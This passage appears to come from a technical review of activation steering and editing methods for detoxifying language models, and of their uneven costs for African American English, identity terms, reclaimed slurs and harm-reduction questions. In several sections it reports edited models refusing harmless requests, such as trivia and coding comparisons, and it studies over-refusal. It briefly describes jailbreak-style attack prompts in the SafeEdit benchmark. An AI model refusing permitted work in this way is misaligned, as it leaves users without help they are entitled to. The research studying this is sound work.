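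*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSAS, a method that varies the strength of the edit instead of switching it fully on or off. DSAS trains a linear probe at each layer on just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The probe estimates the probability that a token is toxic, and this estimate sets how much of the edit the token receives. DSAS can control various kinds of steering, and in the table below it controls the same difference-of-means steering that appears as "unconditional". For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by more than 3%.

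| Model | Steering | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.5% | 14.81 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unconditional | 4.5% | 15.52 | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CAST | 14.1% | 14.83 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DSAS | 3.5% | 14.78 | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unconditional | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAST | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |
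| Qwen 2.5 7B | DSAS | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |

DSAS reduced toxicity more than unconditional steering did and raised perplexity slightly less, with almost the same MMLU score. CAST did well on Qwen but didn't reduce toxicity much on Gemma, because its gate switched the steering on too rarely.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also added random noise to the probe's training data. As the noise increased, the probe's estimates moved towards 0.5 for every text, so DSAS became unconditional steering at half strength. They call this a safe failure, and for random noise it is. But a probe that has learned to associate African American English (AAE) with toxicity would apply more of the edit to AAE than to other text.

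### GAPS

CAST and DSAS have a gate, but whenever they steer, they change every dimension (each number in the list of activations). *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two more gates for each dimension.

The separability gate decides in advance which dimensions the edit may touch. As in AurA, each dimension gets an AUROC for how well it separates toxic from non-toxic examples. With $N$ examples of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative dimension varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

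$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{2N+1}{12N^2}}.$$

GAPS keeps a dimension only if its AUROC is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples of each kind, so it kept dimensions with an AUROC below about 0.46 or above about 0.54.

The posterior gate then works while the model writes. For each dimension, GAPS fits one bell curve to the activations on toxic examples and another to those on non-toxic examples. It steers the dimension only if the current activation $h_d$ is more likely under the toxic curve:

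$$\frac{p(h_d\mid\text{toxic})}{p(h_d\mid\text{toxic})+p(h_d\mid\text{non-toxic})}>\frac12.$$

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on top of CAST and DSAS, with the same limits on side effects as in the DSAS experiment. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B. The MMLU score is the average probability of the correct answer.

| Steering | Toxic output | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
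| None | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

The best combination left 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000 (0.48%), compared with 326 (6.52%) without steering. The researchers tuned the separability threshold on the same test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the other thresholds they tried gave toxicity rates of 0.40% to 0.70%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, GAPS cut DSAS's toxic output from 4.06% to 2.32%. Unconditional steering had higher perplexity than CAST or DSAS at the same level of toxicity in both models, though on Qwen all the methods had similar MMLU scores over most of the range.

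The dimension gates can be poorly selective. For example, if a dimension has an AUROC of 0.6 and its toxic and non-toxic activations follow bell curves of equal width, its posterior gate opens for about 43% of non-toxic activations. Protecting harmless text therefore depends mainly on the CAST or DSAS gate, while GAPS limits how much of the activation changes once that gate opens.

The posterior gate also assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. If only 5% of real text is toxic, an activation must be more than 19 times as likely under the toxic curve as under the non-toxic one before the text is more likely toxic than not. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that users could adjust this assumption, but didn't test doing so.

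Neither gate distinguishes toxicity from dialect. A dimension that responded only to AAE would pass the separability gate if AAE's share of the toxic set were just over eight percentage points higher than its share of the non-toxic set. Its posterior gate would then open for AAE, whether hostile or friendly, because the activation is more common among the toxic examples. The sets came from RealToxicityPrompts, which uses Perspective's toxicity scores, so harmless AAE that Perspective scored as too toxic could have ended up in the toxic set.

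### A lower average cost, concentrated on fewer people

Suppose that 90% of harmless texts are in White-aligned English (WAE) and 10% in AAE, and that a gate wrongly opens for 2% of the WAE texts and 10% of the AAE texts. These figures are illustrative. The share of harmless texts that the edit disturbs is

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.10=0.028,$$

or 2.8%, compared with 100% for unconditional steering. But an AAE text is five times as likely to be disturbed as a WAE text, and AAE accounts for 36% of the disturbed texts.

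The gate still benefits AAE speakers as a group, since 90% of their harmless texts now escape the edit, but some benefit less than others. Someone whose everyday style triggers the edit will probably trigger it in message after message, so the gate gives that person little protection.

The edit may also be stronger when it acts. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that individual toxic and non-toxic tokens in Gemma 2 2B were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages of toxic and non-toxic sentences. They concluded that gated steering should be about 2.84 times as strong as unconditional steering. If damage grows in proportion to strength, the gated edit does 28% as much damage as the unconditional edit to the average AAE text in the example, but 284% as much to an AAE text that opens the gate fully.

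This may not show up in perplexity measured over a large collection. Suppose that opening the gate doubles the perplexity of a harmless text. Perplexity is calculated from an average of logarithms, so if the texts are equally long, perplexity over the whole collection is multiplied by $2^{0.028}$, a rise of about 2%. On WAE alone it rises by 1.4%. Both are well under the 5% limit used to test DSAS and GAPS, even though perplexity rises by 7% on the AAE texts as a group and doubles on some of them.

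*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) found a similar discrepancy in edits that make models refuse dangerous requests. It tested four steering methods, including CAST, on harmless prompts that shared either wording or structure with a dangerous one. Models could refuse many more of these harmless prompts while their MMLU scores stayed nearly unchanged, so a general benchmark can fail to detect the increase in refusals. The result doesn't show that gating causes the increase, because one of the four methods has no gate.

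Raising the gate's threshold would reduce false positives on both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English, but it might not close the gap between them. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity classifier had a higher false positive rate on AAE at every threshold except the extremes.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* weakens or turns off steering when a prompt is unlike the examples used to build the edit. This could protect a dialect missing from those examples, but not one that appears in them mainly in insults. The researchers tested the effect on other abilities only for truthfulness steering, where mathematics and MMLU scores stayed close to those of the unedited model.

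### Slurs as triggers

A feature chosen from a list of slurs may respond to a slur no matter who uses it, because the list has no examples of friendly or hostile sentences that could help distinguish reclaimed uses from insults. Some SAE features may depend on context, but the selection method had no way to favor them, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss context-dependent toxicity.

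The form of the gate affects how much of a friendly message the edit disrupts. If a woman greets her friends with the b-word, per-token steering changes how the model processes that word, while per-input steering changes how it processes the whole greeting. The same applies to "I saw his ass yesterday". A plain mention of an identity may be safer with this method than with one that compares toxic and non-toxic texts, because "gay" can be common in toxic comments without being a swear word.

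Goyal and colleagues checked whether per-token steering erased knowledge about offensive words. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. The edited model still answered sensibly but censored or altered some of the words, which the researchers call "the ideal outcome". That is reasonable for those questions, but a writer who wants help with a memoir or lyrics containing a reclaimed slur would need the model to reproduce the word accurately. The researchers didn't test such requests.

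Chance and colleagues found that annotators weigh context differently for different slurs. A single threshold on a word-triggered feature is therefore unlikely to match the annotators' judgments. Reclaimed slurs can also account for much of a detector's bias against a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model used as a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 mistakes on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

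### Errors by group

No known study reports a steering gate's false positive rate separately for AAE and WAE, or for identity mentions and reclaimed slurs. Published figures combine all texts. The DSAS probes correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 held-out comments, half of which were toxic. If the probes misclassified toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, their false positive rate would be 20% to 24%. That is far higher than in the worked example, though online comments are harder to classify than most messages to a chatbot.

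Measuring the rates by group would be fairly easy. A gate produces a number as soon as the model reads a text, so a researcher could run matched harmless sentences in AAE and WAE through the model, without generating any output, and count how often the gate opens for each dialect. With an SAE gate, the researcher could also see which feature and which word opened it.

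## What has been measured on dialect and identity text

Most of the direct measurements of how detoxification affects harmless text that is written in a dialect or mentions an identity come from two 2021 papers, both on models that are now very old. More recent studies measured how internal edits affect different groups of people, but those edits were meant to change facts, refusals or guesses about race, not toxicity.

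### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, the output filter and DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic comments to try to make its output less toxic. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset. The researchers dropped comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. This removed many of the comments that raters disagreed on, but not those that most raters misread in the same way.

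PPLM is the closest of the four to current internal edits. It trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations, then changes the activations so that the classifier rates them as less toxic. If the classifier is a linear probe with the estimate $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, the change to $h$ that most quickly makes "non-toxic" more likely is the gradient

$$\nabla_h \log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h+b)\big)=-\,\sigma(w\cdot h+b)\,w.$$

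This subtracts more of the probe's direction $w$ when the text looks more toxic, much as DSAS does. But PPLM repeats the calculation several times for each token and passes the change back through the network, so its effect on earlier activations depends on the text, whereas ordinary steering uses the same direction every time.

To measure side effects, Xu and colleagues took harmless tweets in White-aligned English (WAE) and versions of the same tweets in African American English (AAE). They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing at least one of 26 identity terms, such as "lesbian", "latino" and "muslims". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on the identity-term tweets. This means the typical probability the model assigned to the next token fell to about 48% of its earlier value on the WAE tweets and 23% on the identity-term tweets.

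The perplexity gap between AAE and WAE widened as detoxification became stronger for every method tested, and it widened most with GeDi. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest GeDi setting shown.

Part of that huge figure comes from how GeDi works. It multiplies each token's probability by a second model's estimate that the text is non-toxic, raised to a power $\omega$. If this costs AAE an extra $\delta$ per token in log probability at $\omega=1$, the ratio of the two perplexities is roughly

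$$3\,e^{\omega\delta}.$$

A high enough $\omega$ therefore makes even a small bias very large. Xu and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.3 for their main comparison because the default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. The trend is better evidence than the figure of 400, which comes from a model that would be useless for AAE.

The researchers also gave each model the first half of each of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the unedited GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except DAPT made the text less fluent. On every measure of quality, the crowdworkers chose the detoxified continuation less often for AAE prompts than for WAE prompts. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where they preferred GeDi's continuations half as often for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts.

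The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect. The raters may also not have known AAE well, which could have affected their judgments of fluency and style. Still, the ratings agree with the perplexities, and a rater doesn't need to know much AAE to notice when a story suddenly changes subject.

### Other explanations for the gap

The labeled texts were comments, while the test texts came from Twitter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably caused part of the rise in perplexity. It could also have caused part of the gap between AAE and WAE. If AAE is rarer than WAE in the comments, further training on them would make a model worse at AAE even if the labels were perfect. A control model trained on comments chosen at random, regardless of toxicity, would have separated this effect from that of biased labels, but the paper doesn't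 include one.

The test used Perspective API scores to select harmless tweets, and errors in those scores could bias the results in either direction. Perspective overrates the toxicity of AAE, so the AAE tweets that passed were probably those that least resembled AAE, and the test may understate the damage. For tweets that mention identities, the test may overstate it. A tweet can be hostile to "jews" or "blacks" without a rude word, and Perspective may score it as harmless. Successful detoxification should make such tweets less probable, so some of the 4.3-fold rise may be intended.

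GPT-2 was already much worse at AAE before detoxification. This doesn't undermine the PPLM figures, which compare the same texts before and after. But it may mean that GPT-2's ability to model AAE was unusually easy to damage, and a model trained on more AAE might lose less.

### A larger model and different texts

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-2 Medium, trained on a cleaned collection of web pages called C4. They also tested PPLM and an output filter, but their results on dialect come from filtering the training data. For the strongest filter, they deleted every document that Perspective scored above 0.05 and trained a new model on the remaining 22%. This shows the effect of selecting training data with a biased classifier, though it isn't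 an internal edit because it doesn't change a finished model.

Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Before filtering, the loss on Wikipedia sentences was almost the same for male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414). Filtering raised the loss more for female actors. It also raised the loss more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better (3.46) than text about European Americans (3.68).

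This eases two of the doubts about Xu and colleagues' results on identity. The damage fell on the group the model had handled best, so a weak baseline can't explain it, and the text came from Wikipedia biographies, which contain little hidden hostility.

The evidence on dialect is harder to interpret. Filtering raised loss more on AAE tweets than on WAE tweets, consistent with Xu and colleagues' results. The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on WAE, which makes its perplexity about 2.1 times as high on AAE. But Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets and 15.4% of the WAE tweets above 0.5. On web documents, the strongest filter raised loss by 34% for those scoring above 0.5 and by only 7% for those with the lowest scores. Some of the larger increase on AAE could therefore come from toxic tweets, and some from harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic.

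Before filtering, 4.1% of a model's continuations that the Perspective classifier flagged as toxic contained the word "gay". After the strongest filtering, 30.2% did. This share can rise without the model writing about gay people more often, because as real insults disappear, the classifier's mistakes make up more of what it still flags. Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless, so an engineer who keeps strengthening the edit to lower the score further will mainly suppress harmless text.

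The classifier also exaggerated how much toxicity AAE prompts produced. Welbl and colleagues gave the models tweets to continue and counted how often the classifier scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. Strong filtering reduced this rate from 72% to 22% for AAE prompts and from 59% to 14% for WAE prompts, so AAE prompts still appeared to produce more toxicity. But human raters' average toxicity scores fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE and from 0.10 to 0.04 for WAE, with 100 samples in each group and standard errors of up to 0.04. By the human ratings, detoxification reduced toxicity at least as much for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts.

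Unlike Xu and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues found hardly any loss in the quality of generated text. None of their methods changed the ratings for grammar, comprehensibility or consistency by more than four percentage points, though the researchers removed degenerate PPLM samples before the raters saw them. Their prompts came from general web text, not from dialect, so the two studies don't contradict each other on AAE.

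### What a small rise in perplexity can hide

Welbl and colleagues also prove that perplexity can miss severe bias. Imagine a filter that accepts every text except those that mention women, which it accepts with probability $\varepsilon$. If the original model gives text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$, the filtered model gives it

$$\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,p(x),$$

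where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate and so at most 1. The text pays this penalty once, however long it is. Spread over $n$ tokens, the loss per token rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the filter lets a text about women through once in a hundred million tries. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the loss rises by no more than 0.018 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 2%. That increase would be within the 5% limit used to test DSAS and GAPS.

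The proof covers output filters. PPLM and internal edits change each token during generation, so their penalties can build up and perplexity can detect them, as it did for Xu and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues still advise against treating a small rise in perplexity as evidence of low bias for any method. An edit could make a model avoid a topic while still predicting text about it well after someone else raises it.

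Neither study measured the effect on reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't write them, although they accept that this would be wrong for some applications. Even if they are right, their argument applies only to what a model writes. The model still needs to interpret a message correctly when a user calls a friend by a reclaimed slur.

### The missing replication

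No known study has repeated either experiment with a toxicity edit on a model from 2024 or later, even though *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that unedited models still have a dialect gap.

A few newer studies come close to measuring the cost to particular groups. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) detoxified Mistral-7B and reported results for 13 groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and people with physical disabilities. The method removed toxicity about evenly across the groups. This measures the benefit to each group, but a model could become less toxic about all of them and still get much worse at discussing some.

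*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) measured damage to neutral text by language, not dialect. In aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual model, the average perplexity on neutral text in seven languages was 35 before detoxification. It rose to about 123 after training on Spanish data but fell to about 30 after training on Arabic data. The damage depends on the training data, and a single average for "neutral text" would hide large differences. These results don't show how two dialects of English would compare.

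The closest test on AAE suggests the opposite. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. Without the safeguards, accuracy on AAE questions was only 1% lower, but the explanations scored 11% higher for ease of reading. The paper interprets this as a stronger tendency to simplify answers for AAE speakers, which would mean that safety training reduced a dialect bias.

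That is a reason not to assume that every safety measure harms AAE. But the comparison covers answers to AAE questions, which would change in the same way if the uncensored model wrote more plainly for everyone. The safeguards also include much more than detoxification, and a reasoning test doesn't measure whether the model can continue a story in AAE.

### Editing facts

*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,516 edits to facts about people and examines whether the side effects differed by race, region and gender. One edit changes the native language of the engineer Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The researchers then asked the model about other people whose native language is English, such as Barack Obama. They subtracted the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one and recorded how much the edit changed this difference.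 A negative number means that the edit lowered the model's confidence in a true fact about someone else.

They used three methods on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The first was constrained fine-tuning. In the second, MEND, another network predicts how to change the weights. The third, MEMIT, calculates a change to the MLP weights directly. These are the average effects of editing somebody's citizenship:

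| Group asked about | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.07 |
| East Asian | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| South Asian | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.23 |
| Jewish | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| White | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

MEND reduced the model's confidence most for facts about East Asian and Black people. But MEMIT increased its confidence about both groups, and for birthplace edits, MEND reduced confidence slightly more for white people (−0.15) than for Black people (−0.13). The paper's summary that models become less confident about Asian and African subjects is therefore too general. The results by region are also hard to use, because the appendix gives MEMIT's effect on the citizenship of African subjects as +0.11 in one table and −0.11 in another. In four versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, MEMIT's citizenship edits changed the average for any racial group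 by about 0.02 at most.

The side effects were larger for the people whose facts were edited. After MEMIT changed a person's gender, GPT-J's accuracy on their field of work dropped from 24% to 7%. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of biographies from before and after MEMIT edits and found more sexism after changes of gender and more xenophobia after changes of citizenship. One edited model generated a description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Most of the gender edits went from male to female, and most of the citizenship edits went from a European country to one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so the annotators mostly saw changes in one direction.

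The main lesson for toxicity edits is that two methods with the same goal can harm different groups. The results for particular groups shouldn't be assumed to carry over from factual edits. A factual edit replaces one stored fact with another, whereas a toxicity edit is meant to change a whole style of language. Knowledge about Black people also differs from the ability to understand African American English.

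### Steering other behaviors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested activation steering on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used five methods to remove refusals, reduce false statements or reduce bias, and then measured the effects on the models' other behaviors. To test explicit bias, they asked each model whether it agreed with hostile statements from ToxiGen about groups. To test implicit bias, they used multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers.

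The side effects depended heavily on the model. Removing refusals made Llama much more likely to fail the explicit bias test but hardly affected Qwen. Steering against false statements caused large swings in implicit bias in Gemma and Llama. Steering Qwen against bias sometimes improved its result on one bias test but worsened it on the other. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average in every case.

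Siu and colleagues used CAST, a gate that limits when steering is applied, and it usually caused fewer side effects than unrestricted steering. It worked poorly for bias because questions about bias looked too much like ordinary requests, so the gate turned steering on when it shouldn't have. A gate for toxicity could have the same problem with harmless text about identity, but none of the steering in this study targeted toxic language, and the tests contain no dialect. A model can reject every hostile statement in ToxiGen and still be unable to continue a friendly sentence about the same group.

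Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of such side effects. They measured how steering one behavior, such as brevity, affected each of the others in a set of 67. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation.

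Cosine similarity is symmetric, but the side effects of steering often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, yet steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. An overlap between a toxicity direction and a dialect direction is therefore limited evidence of how an edit will affect dialect in the model's writing. The overlap determines how far the edit shifts dialect at the layer where it acts, but later layers can amplify, cancel or reverse the effect on the output.

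### Neurons that respond to race

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5 7B for neurons associated with race and ethnicity. They trained probes to recognize which group a ToxiGen statement was about, looked in the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output direction was similar to a probe's, and checked which words each neuron makes more likely. One neuron in Llama promotes common Chinese surnames. Another promotes "African", "Afro" and an outdated and often offensive word for Black people, and a neuron in Qwen promotes both "African" and "slavery".

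If a toxicity edit weakened one of these mixed neurons because of the offensive word, it would also make the neutral name for the group less likely. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether a search for toxicity would select these neurons, so that step remains an inference. Their figures also suggest that many of the neurons respond to more than one group. Those associated with Asian and Native American people were often no more active on text about those groups than on other text.

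The researchers then intervened on similar neurons, found with probes trained on hospital notes. They asked each model to guess a patient's race from notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of the neurons tied to explicit racial terms, at five times the strength, corrected about 80% of Llama's most common type of error. It corrected 75% of such errors in Mistral and 100% in Qwen, though those models had made only 16 and 27 of them. At 20 times the strength, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

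The test covered only notes that the models had already misclassified. An intervention that simply made the models less likely to answer "Asian" would therefore correct many errors without improving their judgment, and could introduce new errors for patients who are Asian. The experiment shows that intervening on a small set of neurons can change how a model treats identity, but it can't show what would happen to AAE because the clues in the notes were languages and countries, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter.

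## Edits that teach refusal, and harm-reduction information

Researchers now also use "detoxification" for edits that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. These edits may also suppress harm-reduction advice, even though it isn't rude, because a worried question about an overdose can look much like a dangerous request.

### When the safe answer is a refusal

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark covering nine kinds of unsafe content. One is offensiveness and another is illegal activity, which includes illicit substances, fraud and hacking. For each category, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write 60 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred it from answering. They combined these with 48 attack prompts, which try to trick a model into answering, for example by having it play a villain who explains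 his plan.

GPT-4 also wrote the safe answers. Its instructions were to apologize, say that it couldn't fulfill the request, and explain why, so the safe answers are refusals by design. A model could also respond to a risky question by declining the dangerous part and offering safer information, but an edit based on these answers has no examples of that.

SafeEdit also labels some harmless questions as harmful. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a SafeEdit test case that treats a request for a list of adult film unions as pornography. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but this label seems to be based on the topic alone.

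### DINM

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also developed an edit called DINM, which needs only one attack prompt $X$, with one unsafe answer and one refusal. It works in three steps:

1. Run the unsafe answer and the refusal through the model, and find the layer where their activations are furthest apart. This is the layer $\ell$ with the largest value of $\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}}-h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert$.
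2. Freeze everything except the weights with which that layer's MLP writes its output.
3. Train those weights for a few steps to reduce

$$-c\,\log P_{\text{new}}(\text{refusal}\mid X)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid q)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Here it penalizes any change in how the model answers one ordinary prompt $q$, such as a request for an email apologizing for a late order. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. DINM also adds an instruction to every user's message to answer reasonable requests correctly.

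The edit used a single example but generalized well to other unsafe prompts, where the share of safe responses rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. The choice of layer also mattered, since the average success rate fell from 96.6% to 67.9% when Wang and colleagues edited a randomly chosen layer of Mistral instead. However, the two answers that DINM compares differ in compliance as well as harmfulness, so the "toxic layer" may simply be the one that best separates answering from refusing.

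After the edits, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55.2% to 53.4% for Llama 2 and from 51.2% to 47.5% for Mistral. Some of the new errors were refusals. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually apologized and said that they had no opinions or biases.

The penalty in the second term should have prevented this, but it made little difference. Without it, Llama 2's trivia accuracy was 54.8%, slightly higher than with it, and Mistral's was 46.1%. Keeping the answer to one ordinary prompt fixed apparently does little to protect the answers to others.

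### ToxEdit

Lu and colleagues call this problem over-editing. To measure it, they gave models harmless requests before and after an edit and scored how similar the two answers were in meaning, with 100 for identical answers. This test showed far more damage from DINM than the trivia scores had. One edited model refused to explain the main differences between Python and JavaScript, and another refused to suggest food for a sick girlfriend.

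Their alternative, ToxEdit, adds a linear classifier that labels each request harmful or harmless based on the activations of the prompt's last token at one layer. If the label is harmful, the model uses an edited copy of that layer's MLP output weights, trained to produce refusals. Otherwise it uses the original weights. The researchers trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts from SafeEdit, and it worked best between layers 10 and 15.

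| Model | Edit | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Similarity on harmless requests | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 33.0% | – | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToxEdit | 98.6% | 95.4 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 43.5% | – | 55.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | DINM | 86.7% | 13.6 | 53.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | ToxEdit | 98.7% | 98.0 | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 20.6% | – | 59.2% |
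| Mistral 7B | DINM | 74.0% | 66.2 | 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | ToxEdit | 98.0% | 94.6 | 59.4% |

The Llama 3 results suggest that general benchmarks can mislead. The model had almost the same trivia accuracy after DINM as after ToxEdit, but after DINM its answers to harmless requests bore almost no resemblance to its original ones. This is possibly because the similarity test put a safety instruction before each request, while the trivia test used a standard toolkit that may not have. The safety scores can also mislead, because the classifier that assigns them counts meaningless repetition as safe, a problem known as pseudo-detoxification.

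Nearly all of ToxEdit's selectivity comes from the gate. When Lu and colleagues removed it from Llama 3, the similarity score dropped from 95.4 to 6.7. The gate also depends on its training data more than the main results suggest. When it was trained on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources, the model still refused almost every unsafe prompt, but similarity fell to about 65. That is about the same as the 64.7 they report for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, though they describe it as slightly lower than ToxEdit's original score.

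The harmless requests in these tests were also easy to recognize as harmless. Drawing a house out of keyboard characters, for example, has nothing to do with smuggling. A high similarity score on such requests is good news for most users, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer a question about fentanyl.

### Why harm-reduction questions are exposed

Suppose someone asks, "How can I tell if my friend has overdosed on heroin?" A good answer would list signs such as very slow breathing and tell the person to call emergency services. The question names an illegal drug and describes its use, as a harmful request might, but the person is asking in order to keep someone alive.

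A simple calculation shows how a gate could confuse the two. The numbers are illustrative. Let $d$ be a direction for the topic of drugs and $p$ a direction for harmful purpose, at right angles and both of length 1. If all the harmful training prompts are about drugs and none of the harmless ones are, the difference of means is $v=d+p$. The overdose question has the activation $d$, and its position along $v$, on a scale from 0 for the average harmless prompt to 1 for the average harmful one, is

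$$\frac{d\cdot v}{v\cdot v}=\frac12.$$

The overdose question would score exactly at the threshold of a gate set halfway between the two averages, and a little more drug vocabulary would open the gate. If the two training sets contained equal shares of drug questions, $v$ would equal $p$ and the overdose question would score 0.

In SafeEdit, illicit drugs are only part of one of the nine categories, so they would contribute much less to a difference of means. But ToxEdit's gate is a trained classifier, so it could still rely on mentions of drugs, as Cho and colleagues' identity-hate probe relied on the word "gays".

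DINM has a different weakness. It edits the model using a single request that should be refused, which isn't enough to determine whether the reason is the topic, the wording or the purpose. If the request is about drugs, the edit could lower its loss by making the model refuse anything about drugs, and keeping the answer about the late order unchanged wouldn't discourage this.

Existing safety systems respond to vocabulary. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) cites XSTest, a test made of safe questions that sound dangerous. The XSTest paper attributed excessive refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which models respond to particular words instead of what the question means. Blocklists can fail in the same way. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work that found that lists of sexual vocabulary suppress text from sex educators.

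Correcting the labels may not solve this. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) observes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests, and that existing methods do little to explain why. Lopsided training data could be one reason, as with identity terms.

### Refusal and over-refusal inside models

The evidence suggests that it is difficult, at least with steering, to make a model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones. An engineer could do so if the two kinds of refusal depended on separate parts of the model.

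In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers then added each one to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

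They tested the steered models on 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The unsteered model had handled half of each set wrongly, so every model started with an accuracy of 50%. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 90% of the harmful requests and at least 90% of the harmless ones. Accuracy always stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

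The directions did change the style of the refusal. Some made the model point out that it isn't human, while others produced warnings about illegality or harm. The result looks extreme because these steering strengths were close to the maximum useful level, but Joad and colleagues found that the two refusal rates also rose together as they increased the strength. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* reports a similar link across models on OR-Bench, a large test of over-refusal.

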